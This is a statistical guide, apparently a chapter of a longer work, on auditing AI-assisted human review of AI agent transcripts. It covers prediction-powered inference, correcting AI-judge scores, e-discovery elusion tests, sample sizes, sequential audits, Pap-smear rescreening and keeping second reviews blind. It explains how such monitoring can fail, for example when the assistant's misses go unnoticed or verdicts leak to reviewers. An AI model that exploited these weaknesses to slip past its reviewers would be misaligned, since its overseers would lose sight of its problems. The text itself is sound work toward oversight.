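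This estimate is right on average but less precise than one based on the human labels alone. Its standard error for the number of problems in all 20,000 transcripts is about 92, compared with 63 for scaling up the human findings. The assistant's many false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. Song and colleagues show that when people label only a small fraction of the items, PPI helps if the variance of the machine's verdicts is less than twice their covariance with the human labels.

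A later version of the method avoids this loss by multiplying every machine verdict in the formula by a number *λ* between 0 and 1. Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 removes the machine verdicts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the machine is biased. In the example, the best value is about 0.28, which lowers the standard error to 56, the same precision as about 1,260 human labels without the assistant.

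In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a limit on the possible saving when language models judge other models' output. No unbiased method of this kind can make the human labels worth more than 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times their number, where *ρ* is the correlation between machine verdicts and human labels. If the judge is right less often than the model it evaluates, the labels are worth at most twice their number. In the paper's experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones.

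If an assistant makes more errors than there are problems to find, it cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit applies in the example even though the assistant is right about 98% of the transcripts, because it is wrong about 2% of them and only 1% contain a problem.

PPI also depends on three assumptions, which Song and colleagues set out for the original method:

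- **Random labelling.** The labelled items must be a random sample of all the items. If some were more likely to be selected than others, the organisation has to weight the human-minus-machine differences, as it weights findings in a stratified audit.
- **A separate machine.** Nobody may have trained the machine on the labelled items. If developers improve the assistant with audit results and then use the same results to measure it, its errors look too small and the confidence intervals are too narrow.
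- **Complete inputs.** The machine must have the information it needs to give a verdict on every item, labelled or not.

PPI is better suited to estimating how common problems are than to finding what assisted review missed. The assistant missed most of the problems in the cleared transcripts, so its verdicts provide little information about them.

### Correcting the scores of AI judges

An older correction, by Rogan and Gladen, starts from the machine's error rates:

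estimated share = (share that the machine flags + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The sensitivity and specificity here are the assistant's, and the organisation estimates them from items that people have labelled. In the example, the assistant flags 2.5% of transcripts, its sensitivity is 75% and its specificity is about 98.2%, which gives the correct estimate of 1%. But when problems are rare, a small error in the specificity has a large effect. If the organisation estimated the specificity from the labelled sample as 97.7%, the 1% would fall to about 0.3%.

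*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Unlike PPI, it allows the labelled items to contain a different share of problems from the rest, so an organisation could reuse a labelled collection in which it had deliberately gathered many problems. However, the judge must make errors at the same rates on the labelled items as on the rest, which may not be true if the gathered problems are unusually obvious.

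In a simulation with a fairly inaccurate judge, confidence intervals based on its raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected score to be more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

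Other recent work extends these methods. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a stratified version for judges that are more accurate on some kinds of output than on others. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning a study that uses PPI. *Metric Match* (2026) deliberately selects the texts that people label, rather than sampling them at random, to estimate how closely a judge's scores follow human ones. An audit that estimates missed problems should use deliberate selection only if each item's chance of selection is known.

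### Elusion tests and the Broiler Chicken order

Lawyers have run audits of this kind for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the *responsive* ones, those that match the other side's requests. In *technology-assisted review*, software learns from lawyers' decisions and predicts which of the remaining documents are responsive, so people do not have to read them all.

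ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, describes an *elusion test* as a random sample of the documents that the party will neither hand over nor have people review. The share of responsive documents in the sample indicates how many there are among all the documents set aside. That share can be tiny even if the search missed a great deal. In the transcript example, only 0.2% of cleared items contain a problem, but they make up a fifth of all items with problems.

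ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall (sensitivity). It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked responsive and those they marked non-responsive, since reviewers make mistakes with both.

Reviewers also have a motive to find little in an elusion sample, because every responsive document they find lowers the recall figure. Harbison and colleagues compared elusion tests of a commercial search tool with a fuller test that also checked for documents reviewers had mislabelled. Six categories had both results. Elusion tests gave higher recall than the fuller test in five of them when the original reviewers did the work, and in four when independent reviewers did. In one category, recall was 43% in the fuller test but 67% and 93% in the elusion tests. In another, which had no fuller test, the definition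 of relevance was so vague that reviewers could reject almost everything, and recall appeared to be 98% or 100%. The researchers include the developers of a rival tool, but these results come from different tests of the same product. They consider the fuller test flawed too, so the gap doesn't show exactly how large the error in the elusion tests was.

Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that a recall estimate is valid only if the people judging the sample are independent of the review it tests. The order Grossman signed as the court's special master in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (N.D. Ill. 2018) sets out a procedure with a similar aim. It divides the documents into three groups and requires a random sample from each. The sample sizes in the next table come from the order, and the other figures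 are invented.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers marked as responsive | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Reviewers marked as non-responsive | 200,000 | 500 | 25 | 10,000 |
| Software excluded from human review | 700,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 14,000 |

Each estimate is the group's size times the responsive share of its sample, as in the weighted estimator. Recall is 90,000 / 114,000, or about 79%. An elusion test alone would have given 100,000 / 114,000, or about 88%, because it counts every document marked responsive as correct and leaves out the reviewers' mistakes in the second row.

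The party combines the 3,000 documents into one set that doesn't show which group each document came from or how anyone marked it. A lawyer who knows the case then judges them all. This makes it much harder to apply a stricter standard to the discard pile. However, the order allows that lawyer to have taken part in the original review, so the lawyer may recognize some documents.

The party must then give the other side a table with the lawyer's decision on every document in the sample. It must also hand over any responsive documents it had missed, unless they are privileged. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) link the attention the order received among e-discovery lawyers to the question of whether parties should disclose such validation sets.

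If people read every document, there is no third group, and the order requires a sample of 500 documents marked responsive and 2,500 marked non-responsive. Assisted review of transcripts fits this case because a person reads each one. The organisation in the example would check all 400 flagged transcripts and a random sample of 2,500 cleared ones. The cleared sample would contain about five of the 40 missed problems.

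The order describes a recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but doesn't make it a pass mark. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the search had already found. If a substantial number of important, non-duplicate documents remain, the party has to continue its review and, where warranted, repeat the validation.

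## How many items to audit

The size of an audit should depend on its aim. In the invented example, finding about five missed problems in a sample of 2,500 cleared transcripts would be enough to prove that assisted review misses some problems, but not to estimate precisely how many it misses or to show whether the assistant does more good than harm. Whatever the aim, the sample has to contain enough real problems, so it must be very large when problems are rare.

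### Finding at least one miss

Suppose a share *p* of the cleared items contains a missed problem. A randomly chosen item is free of problems with probability 1 − *p*, so for a sample of *n* items:

chance of finding nothing = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the example, *p* is 40/19,600, or about 0.2%. An audit of 500 cleared transcripts has about a 36% chance of finding no problems, even if the auditors recognise every problem they read.

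The same formula shows how little a clean audit rules out. Set the chance of finding nothing to 5% and solve for *p*. Any higher share of missed problems would produce a clean audit less than 5% of the time, so this value is the 95% upper limit. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is simply:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

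This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After a clean audit of 500 transcripts, the rate of missed problems could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 117 among the 19,600. Assisted review would then have a sensitivity of only 58%.

Drug researchers use the rule to plan safety studies. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, the investigators chose a group of 1,250 patients partly because, if none of them had liver trouble, the true rate would very probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. The number 3 applies only to 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels, which replaces the 3 with about 2.3 for 90% confidence or 4.6 for 99%.

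A clean result also depends on how hard people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing any conclusion from a trial with no adverse events. If unaided auditors would recognise only 25 of the 40 missed problems, or 62.5%, the limit of 117 covers only the problems they can recognise. The limit on all missed problems is 117/0.625, or about 187.

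To choose the sample size in advance, it is easier to think about each missed problem in turn. If auditors read *n* of the *N* cleared items, each missed problem has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample, and all *m* of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives:

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*m*))

With 40 missed problems among 19,600 transcripts, the organisation needs to audit about 1,415 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If its auditors can recognise only 25 of the 40, it needs to audit about 2,200.

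This version of the formula accounts for the size of the pile, which matters when the sample is a large part of it. *Missing data as data* notes that hearing of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents is much better evidence than hearing of none from 10%. Suppose the auditors read half of the cleared transcripts and find no problems. If there were five missed problems, all five would be in the unread half only one time in 32, so the organisation can be 95% confident that there are no more than four, whereas the rule of three would have given a limit of six.

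A 95% chance of finding one miss is a sensible target when a single miss would change what the organisation does, for example when the problem is so dangerous that the organisation would withdraw the assistant after one miss. Most organisations, though, already assume their reviewers miss something and want to know how much.

### Estimating how many problems reviewers missed

When an audit finds only a few misses, the usual confidence interval works badly (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors). Suppose auditors read one in 20 of the cleared transcripts, 980 in all, and find two missed problems. The estimated total is 40, but the interval runs from −15 to 95.

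The *exact binomial interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this. Its lower limit is the value of *p* at which an audit would find at least this many misses only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the value at which an audit would find this many or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The next table shows this interval for audits of different sizes that all happen to give the correct estimate of 40.

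| Cleared transcripts audited | Misses found | 95% interval for all misses | Implied sensitivity of assisted review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 980 | 2 | 5 to 144 | 53% to 97% |
| 2,450 | 5 | 13 to 93 | 63% to 92% |
| 4,900 | 10 | 19 to 73 | 69% to 89% |
| 9,800 | 20 | 24 to 62 | 72% to 87% |

An audit of 980 transcripts cannot distinguish a review that catches nearly everything from one that misses almost half.

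The larger audits are slightly more precise than the table shows, because the exact binomial interval assumes the pile is infinite. Once auditors have read half of the pile, only the other half is uncertain. The *finite-population correction* accounts for this by multiplying the standard error by √(1 − *n*/*N*). It makes almost no difference for an audit of 980 transcripts, but for 9,800 it reduces the standard error by 29%, and the corresponding exact interval narrows from 24–62 to 29–55.

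To plan an audit, the organisation chooses the margin of error it can accept, *e*, as a share of the cleared items. It then calculates the sample size for an endless pile and applies the correction:

*n*₀ = 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²

*n* = *n*₀/(1 + *n*₀/*N*)

To estimate the 40 misses to within 20 either way, *e* is 20/19,600 and *n*₀ is about 7,500, which the correction reduces to about 5,400. Halving the margin to 10 quadruples *n*₀ to about 30,000, which is more than the number of transcripts, and the correction reduces this to about 11,900, or three-fifths of the pile. The formulas need a guess at *p*, which can come from an earlier audit. With stratification by suspicion score and the best allocation from the previous section, 1,000 audits are as precise as about 1,800 without strata.

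### Comparing assisted and unassisted sensitivity

*McNemar's test* is the standard way to compare sensitivity in paired review. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on evaluating medical AI, describes it for two classifiers that judge the same data. The test uses only the problems that one reviewer caught and the other missed. If assistance made no difference, the number caught only by the unassisted reviewer (*b*) would be about the same as the number caught only by the assisted reviewer (*c*). The difference is significant at the 5% level if (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) is more than 3.84.

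The organisation needs to establish the correct verdict only for items on which the two reviewers differ. It can skip the thousands that both cleared, which saves some work in setting the reference standard.

The number of real problems needed is given in *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the protocol of a dental trial, as follows:

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₁ + *p*₂) + 0.84√(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

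Here *p*₁ is the share of problems that only the unassisted reviewer catches, and *p*₂ is the share that only the assisted reviewer catches. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

In the example, *p*₁ is 12.3% and *p*₂ is 22.3%. The 12.3% represents about 25 problems out of 200 that only the unassisted reviewer found in a mixed pair. The formula requires about 270 real problems. At 1% prevalence, a random sample would need about 27,000 transcripts to include that many, but the organisation reviews only 20,000 a month. Even if it reviewed every transcript in a month both ways, it would have only a 67% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 pairs, the chance is about 7%.

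An audit sample has to be large mostly because the cases it needs to include are rare. *Accuracy and precision of dried urine spot method* compared two tests for a parasitic infection in young children. The researchers needed 164 infected children, and because they expected about 66% of the children to be infected, they had to test only 249. At 1% prevalence, they would have had to test 16,400.

The required sample size also depends on how often the reviewers disagree, which is hard to know in advance. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the share of real cases on which two tests differ. If two reviewers have sensitivities of 70% and 80%, they differ on at least 10% of real problems. This minimum applies when the better reviewer catches everything the other does, and the audit then needs 76 problems. If their misses are independent,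 they differ on 38% and the audit needs 296. An organisation can start with a guess and revise the sample size once it has measured the disagreement. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* proposes a method for doing so.

The choice of test matters less, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional version needs noticeably more pairs than the ordinary one, while a variant called the mid-*p* test needs at most about three more.

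Random assignment, which gives each transcript to only one reviewer, needs many more transcripts. If reviewers confirm problems in a share *r*₁ of the transcripts in one arm and *r*₂ in the other, the number needed in each arm is approximately:

*n* = 7.85(*r*₁ + *r*₂)/(*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

(The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², computed before rounding the two terms.) With 160 confirmed problems per 20,000 transcripts in the assisted arm and 140 in the unassisted arm, each arm needs about 118,000 transcripts. The two-month comparison described earlier, with 20,000 transcripts in each arm, would be far too small to establish the net effect.

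The organisation can learn sooner whether assistance does harm on problems the assistant misses, because the effect there is larger. Reviewers catch 60% of these problems unaided but only 30% with assistance.

| Design | To detect the net effect on all problems | To detect the loss on problems the assistant misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paired review | 27,000 transcripts, each reviewed twice | 17,600 that the assistant cleared, each reviewed twice |
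| Random assignment, equal arms | 118,000 transcripts per arm | 31,000 transcripts per arm |

Random assignment still adds less labour than the other design, because the organisation would do nearly all of the reviews anyway. But it is slow, since two arms of 118,000 transcripts take a year to review and two arms of 31,000 take about three months.

### Getting more problems into the sample

An organisation that cannot review 27,000 transcripts twice can pool smaller monthly audits, but at 1,000 pairs a month this would take 27 months. By then the assistant's developer may have replaced the underlying model, and many of the reviewers may have left. The pooled result would average over these changes, so serious harm from one version of the assistant could go unnoticed. Pooling is reasonable only while the assistant and the way people use it stay much the same.

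Stratifying gets results faster. The assistant flags 500 of the month's transcripts, of which 150 contain problems, so the organisation can collect 150 of the 270 problems it needs by pairing just those 500. A random sample would need 15,000 pairs to collect as many. But assistance helps with the problems that the assistant flags and harms review of the other 50, which are spread over 19,500 transcripts. Auditors who concentrate on the flagged stratum will therefore learn little about the harm, and their overall estimate would be imprecise even with weights.

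A supervisor can get around the rarity of problems by planting 270 transcripts that contain them and having both an assisted and an unassisted reviewer judge each one. The test could then finish in a month, though it would raise the share of transcripts with problems from 1% to about 2.3%.

The result also depends on the mix of seeds. In the example, assistance raises sensitivity by 23 percentage points on problems the assistant flags and lowers it by 30 points on those it misses. Assistance will therefore appear harmful overall if the assistant misses more than about 44% of the seeds, and helpful if it misses fewer. Seeding can measure each effect, but to calculate the net effect, the organisation needs to know what share of real problems the assistant misses.

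### Passing or failing a month's work

Sometimes the organisation only needs to decide whether to accept a month's cleared transcripts or have people review them all again, and doesn't need an estimate. Factories use *acceptance sampling* for this kind of decision. The simplest plans in *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the US standards institute NIST, require only one random sample from each batch. *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines such a plan by its sample size and its acceptance number, the most defects the sample can contain for the batch to pass.

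The chance of rejecting a good batch is called the *producer's risk*, because the manufacturer bears the cost, and the chance of accepting a bad one is the *consumer's risk*. Rejecting a good month of transcripts means paying for 19,600 unnecessary reviews. Accepting a bad month leaves the organisation relying on agents whose problems it has missed.

To calculate these risks, the organisation has to define "good" and "bad". Suppose it regards 20 missed problems in a month as acceptable and 80 as unacceptable.

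| Transcripts audited | Most misses allowed | Chance of rejecting a month with 20 misses | Chance of accepting a month with 80 misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 0 | 40% | 13% |
| 500 | 1 | 9% | 39% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 3% | 5% |

With 500 audits, a plan that allows no misses rejects two good months in five and still accepts one bad month in eight. Allowing one miss means rejecting fewer good months but accepting more bad ones. To reduce both risks, the organisation has to audit more transcripts.

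An *operating characteristic (OC) curve* plots the chance of acceptance against the true number of defects. For the third plan, the chance is 97% with 20 misses, 60% with 40 and 5% with 80. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* recommends these curves for deciding how much testing is worth its cost.

*Sampling Plans with Low Consumers' Risk* (1990) says that most industrial sampling is designed around the producer's risk, and suggests designing for the consumer's risk instead when a batch stands alone or a defect would be severe. Serious problems in AI transcripts count as severe defects, so an organisation should normally set the consumer's risk first and then decide how many false alarms it can tolerate.

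Auditors' own misses mainly increase the consumer's risk. If they recognise only 62.5% of the problems they read, a month with 80 misses looks to them like a month with 50. Under the third plan, they would then accept that month 37% of the time instead of 5%.

### Stopping an audit early

If the first 1,000 transcripts contain no misses, auditors will want to know whether they have to read the other 1,500. NIST's classification includes sequential plans, in which an inspector can sample more items before deciding. But auditors cannot keep applying an ordinary test until the result is conclusive.

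Suppose an organisation compares assisted and unassisted review in ten equal instalments, applies McNemar's test at the 5% level after each one, and stops as soon as the result is significant. If assistance makes no difference, a single test at the end would give a false positive about 5% of the time. With ten tests the rate is about 19%, because each test is another opportunity for a false positive. The rate keeps rising with more tests.

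Election officials have the same problem when they check a count. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the reported result. They stop when the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, or when they have counted every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. Officials want to look at the results after every ballot and stop as early as they safely can, so the limit has to hold whenever they stop.

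*RiLACS* (2021) achieves this with *confidence sequences*. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size, chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each ballot drawn, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. To audit an election between Alice and Bob, officials count a vote for Alice as 1, a vote for Bob as 0 and an invalid ballot as ½. Alice won if the average of all the ballots is more than ½, and officials can stop once the whole interval is above ½. They can also keep drawing ballots for more assurance without exceeding the risk limit.

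An older method, based on the sequential tests that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, needs only simple arithmetic. It can be adapted to the acceptance plan above, with 80 misses as a bad month and 20 as a good one. The auditors keep a score, which starts at 1:

1. For each clean transcript, multiply the score by about 1.0031. This is the probability of a clean transcript in a good month divided by the probability in a bad month.
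2. For each missed problem, divide the score by 4, because a miss is four times as likely in a bad month.
3. Accept the month if the score reaches 20.

In a bad month, the small gains and the occasional large losses balance, so the expected score after any number of transcripts is still 1. This is like a fair bet, and a gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning one pound into 20. The chance of accepting a bad month is therefore at most 5%, even if the auditors look at the score after every transcript. (The calculation treats each draw as independent, which is nearly true while the sample is a small part of the pile.)

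If the auditors find no misses, they can stop after 977 transcripts. Each miss they find adds about 450 more. In a good month, with 20 misses in the pile, they would read about 1,800 transcripts on average, compared with 2,500 under the fixed plan. With 40 misses in the pile, which is between the good and bad cases, the saving disappears. The score then rises so slowly that the audit would often go on for many thousands of transcripts, so the organisation should decide beforehand when to give up and review the whole pile.

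*The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) describes election audits designed for officials who prefer to draw ballots in batches rather than one at a time. Transcript audits would probably work in batches too, because a supervisor has to distribute the work. Unlike a careful hand count, which settles who won, an unaided review of every transcript would still overlook some problems.

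### Fixed percentages and the 10% rule for cervical smears

Many organisations audit a fixed percentage of their work instead of calculating a sample size. The next table shows the results when three organisations that differ only in size each audit 10% of their cleared transcripts, assuming the auditors recognise every problem.

| Cleared transcripts | Missed problems | Transcripts audited | Chance of finding none | Standard error of estimated misses |
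|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,960 | 4 | 196 | 66% | 6 |
| 19,600 | 40 | 1,960 | 1.5% | 19 |
| 196,000 | 400 | 19,600 | almost zero | 60 |

The smallest organisation will probably find nothing, and its standard error is larger than the number it wants to estimate. The largest audits 19,600 transcripts, although auditing about 1,500 would almost certainly reveal a miss. None of the three can compare assisted with unassisted review, because the comparison needs 270 real problems and a random 10% of each organisation's transcripts would contain only about 2, 20 and 200 respectively.

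US law sets such a percentage for cervical smears, also called Pap tests. A screener examines cells from the cervix under a microscope and judges the smear negative if they look normal. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a laboratory to have a qualified person re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners judged negative. The laboratory must choose these cases at random, include some from women at higher risk, and finish re-examining them before it reports their results. It also uses the findings to set each screener's maximum workload, which it must reassess at least every six months.

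Suppose a screener passes 5,000 smears as negative and a colleague rescreens 500 of them. *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists several studies in which people rescreened random samples of negative smears and counted even the mildest abnormalities. They reclassified about 0.2% to 0.7% of the smears. At 0.2%, rescreening 500 smears would find one miss on average, and none 37% of the time. If it found one, the 95% interval for the number of misses that rescreening all 5,000 would find would be 1 to 55.

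That is a poor basis for judging an individual. If one screener misses twice as many abnormal smears as another, so that the audit finds an average of two misses for the first and one for the second, the worse screener will still show as few misses as the better one, or fewer, about 39% of the time.

The sample is even less likely to contain the misses that matter most. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes an audit of Poland's screening programme that identified 613 potential false negatives among women who later had invasive cancer, or 2.1 for every 10,000 negative smears. By the rule of three, a laboratory would have to rescreen about 14,300 negative smears to have a 95% chance of including one. If it rescreened 10% of its negative smears, it would need about 143,000 of them to reach that number. A 10% sample of 10,000 negative smears would contain no such case about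 four times in five.

Rescreeners also overlook most of the abnormal smears they are given. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, used a 25,124-slide trial of an automated slide reader to check human rescreening. At the mildest threshold for abnormality, rescreeners missed 73% of the abnormal slides that the first screening had passed, finding only 11. Routine rescreening lowered the laboratory's false-negative rate by less than 1%.

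This weakness makes laboratories' screening look more sensitive than it is. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, report that most US laboratories calculate a sensitivity well above 95% from rescreening, whereas large blinded studies have consistently found about 80%. When people re-examine only slides already read as negative, the set contains no known abnormal slides to show how many they overlook.

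An alternative is *rapid prescreening*, in which someone looks briefly at every slide before the full examination. At the McGill University Health Center in Montreal, prescreeners spent 45 to 90 seconds on each slide. The full screener didn't know the first result, and a pathologist decided the diagnosis whenever either of them suspected an abnormality. The laboratory calculated the share of known abnormal slides that the prescreeners had caught, then divided the full screeners' apparent false-negative rate by that share. If prescreeners catch half of the abnormal slides, the corrected rate is twice the apparent one. The correction will be too small if the slides that full screeners miss are also unusually hard for prescreeners. With 51,792 slides, the laboratory could estimate sensitivity for individual screeners, which ranged from 64% to 100%.

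Rapid prescreening also finds far more misses than a 10% random review. Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, tried both methods on 6,135 smears. The 10% review found 7 false negatives, while prescreening found 132 and took only twice as long. Sample size explains much of the gap, because a random tenth of the smears would contain only about 13 of those 132.

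A quick second look after the full examination has a similar advantage. In *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, a meta-analysis of 14 studies, Arbyn and Schenck conclude that quickly reviewing all negative smears would find 4.7 times as many additional abnormal slides as fully rescreening 10% of them. For high-grade abnormalities, it would find 7.9 times as many. Overall, each quick look was therefore about half as likely as a full one to find an additional abnormal slide, but reviewers could look at ten times as many slides. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England used rapid review by 1999. At least two in Wales tested it by mixing in slides known to be abnormal.

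The 10% rule has practical advantages. An inspector can easily check that a laboratory has complied, and a few patients get a corrected result before their report goes out. With enough smears, it can also give a precise estimate of the misses that rescreeners can find. The largest study in CDC's table, by Krieger and Naryshkin, covered at least a million smears over 15 years. But a laboratory that rescreens a few hundred smears per screener learns very little about any one screener.

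An organisation that reviews transcripts could try the same approach and have someone skim every transcript, unassisted, before the assisted review. It would get a verdict on all 200 problems each month instead of on the 10 or 20 in a small sample. But skimming may not work on transcripts. A trained screener can take in much of a slide in a minute, but a transcript may run to dozens of pages, with the problem in a single line. The organisation should first test skimming on transcripts with known problems, and if people catch very few of them, it should use the time for full audits.

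## Keeping the second review blind and unassisted

An audit of the right size can still give the wrong result if the second reviewer knows what the first decided. Their agreement is evidence that they are right only if the second didn't copy the first. Likewise, an audit sample measures unaided review only if the auditors work without AI.

### What to hide and how it leaks

The organisation has to hide several things, not only the verdict. The next table lists the main ones for transcript review.

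| What to hide | How it leaks | How to stop the leak |
|---|---|---|
| The first verdict | Both reviewers work in the same record, or the record has a status such as "escalated" | Give each reviewer a separate record |
| The assistant's verdict and explanation | A summary appears above the transcript, or the first reviewer pastes it into a comment | Load only the original transcript |
| Highlights and links | Passages stay coloured, or the transcript opens at a message that the assistant cited | Remove the formatting and open every transcript at the beginning |
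| Queue order | The software sorts transcripts by suspicion score | Shuffle them |
| The reason for the second review | Only flagged transcripts get one | Mix in cleared transcripts |
| The first reviewer's identity | Names, initials, notes or a shift rota | Withhold them until the second verdict is final |

A reviewer can learn almost as much from the queue order as from the assistant's verdict. In the invented example, 30% of the transcripts that the assistant flags contain a problem, compared with about 0.3% of the rest. If the flagged transcripts come first, a reviewer will soon notice that problems have become rare and read the later ones less carefully.

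Breast screening services have had trouble hiding even the first reader's opinion from the second reader. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes an English service whose software can replace the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". The second reader can switch this mask off or look up the opinion in the paper notes, though Cooper and colleagues think busy readers rarely checked the notes. In the Scottish service described in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023), the second reader starts blind but can choose to view the first reader's opinion and identity. De Vries and colleagues could not tell from the records which readers had done so. In the Dutch programme described in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, second readers merely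 aimed not to look at the first opinion before making their own decision.

A second review described as "independent" is not necessarily blind. Some papers on mammography call double reading independent even when the second reader knows the first reader's opinion.

### Reviewers who use AI on their own

Reviewers can still get AI help after an organisation removes its own assistant from the screen, by pasting a transcript into a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about 30% of online workers used a language model to summarise a text when nobody had told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, reduced this by about half.

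Experts do it too. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells software that detects AI-written text, had classified about 21% of the peer reviews for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference as written entirely by AI.

Both figures come from writing tasks, where AI saves the most effort and leaves text that software can check for AI use. They may not apply to reviewers who only mark transcripts as harmful or harmless. But the organisation would find it harder to detect AI use by those reviewers, because their verdicts contain no text to check.

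Secret AI use makes an assistant look less harmful than it is. Of the problems that the assistant misses in the example, reviewers catch 60% unaided and 30% with assistance. Suppose 30% of the supposedly unassisted reviews involve an AI with the same effect. Reviewers in the unassisted arm then catch 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%, and the measured loss shrinks from 30 percentage points to 21. With random assignment, the organisation would need nearly twice as many transcripts to detect the loss.

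### Dependent and independent verification in coding

Survey offices have measured how much a verifier misses when the first answer is visible. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, contrasts dependent verification, in which the verifier sees the first code, with independent verification, in which at least one other person codes the item without seeing the first code and a rule such as a majority vote determines the final code.

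To evaluate the dependent verification of the 1965 Swedish census, three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of the forms. Lyberg took the majority's code as correct and asked an expert to decide when all three differed. A person's relationship to the head of the household was easy to code. In one part of the sample, the original coders had made 19 errors in about 1,150 codes for this variable, and the verifiers removed 53% of them, leaving 9. For the industry a person worked in, which was much harder to code, the original coders had made 80 errors in about 550 codes, and the verifiers removed only 34%.

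These two results alone don't establish that non-blind review works worse on harder items. The easy variable had only 19 errors, so the 95% interval for the share removed runs from 29% to 76%. Lyberg also says his method probably exaggerates the verifiers' failures, because a code could count as wrong even if one of the three skilled coders had chosen it. But he reports that Statistics Sweden often used the rule of thumb that dependent verification leaves half of all errors unchanged.

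If so, an organisation that keeps non-blind review should have its best people do the first review. Suppose one group of coders makes errors in 10% of items and another in 20%, and verifiers from either group remove half of the errors they inspect. If the weaker group codes and the stronger one verifies, 10% of the items end up wrong, compared with 5% if they swap roles. According to Lyberg, this idea came up in the planning of both the 1965 and the 1970 Swedish censuses, but management seemed psychologically resistant to it.

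A later American study seems at first to show that seeing the first answer does little harm. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, compared ways of measuring errors in death-certificate coding at the US National Center for Health Statistics. Coders there translated the medical conditions on each certificate into numbers. For each of 8,973 certificates, the study had the original code and those of five other people:

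- two coders who had worked independently as part of the centre's routine check;
- a verifier who saw the original coder's work;
- an expert who saw the original coder's work and that of one routine checker;
- an expert who saw nobody else's work.

Harris and French based their best estimate of the original coders' error rate on the expert who worked alone, after correcting for the expert's own mistakes.

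| Method | Estimated error rate |
|---|---:|
| Expert working alone (best estimate) | 4.27% |
| Three-way independent verification | 3.75% |
| Non-blind second review | 3.67% |
| Two independent coders, with an expert deciding their disagreements | 3.05% |

Non-blind review did almost as well as three-way independent verification and better than two independent coders with an expert. But Harris and French thought the study conditions had made it look better than it is.

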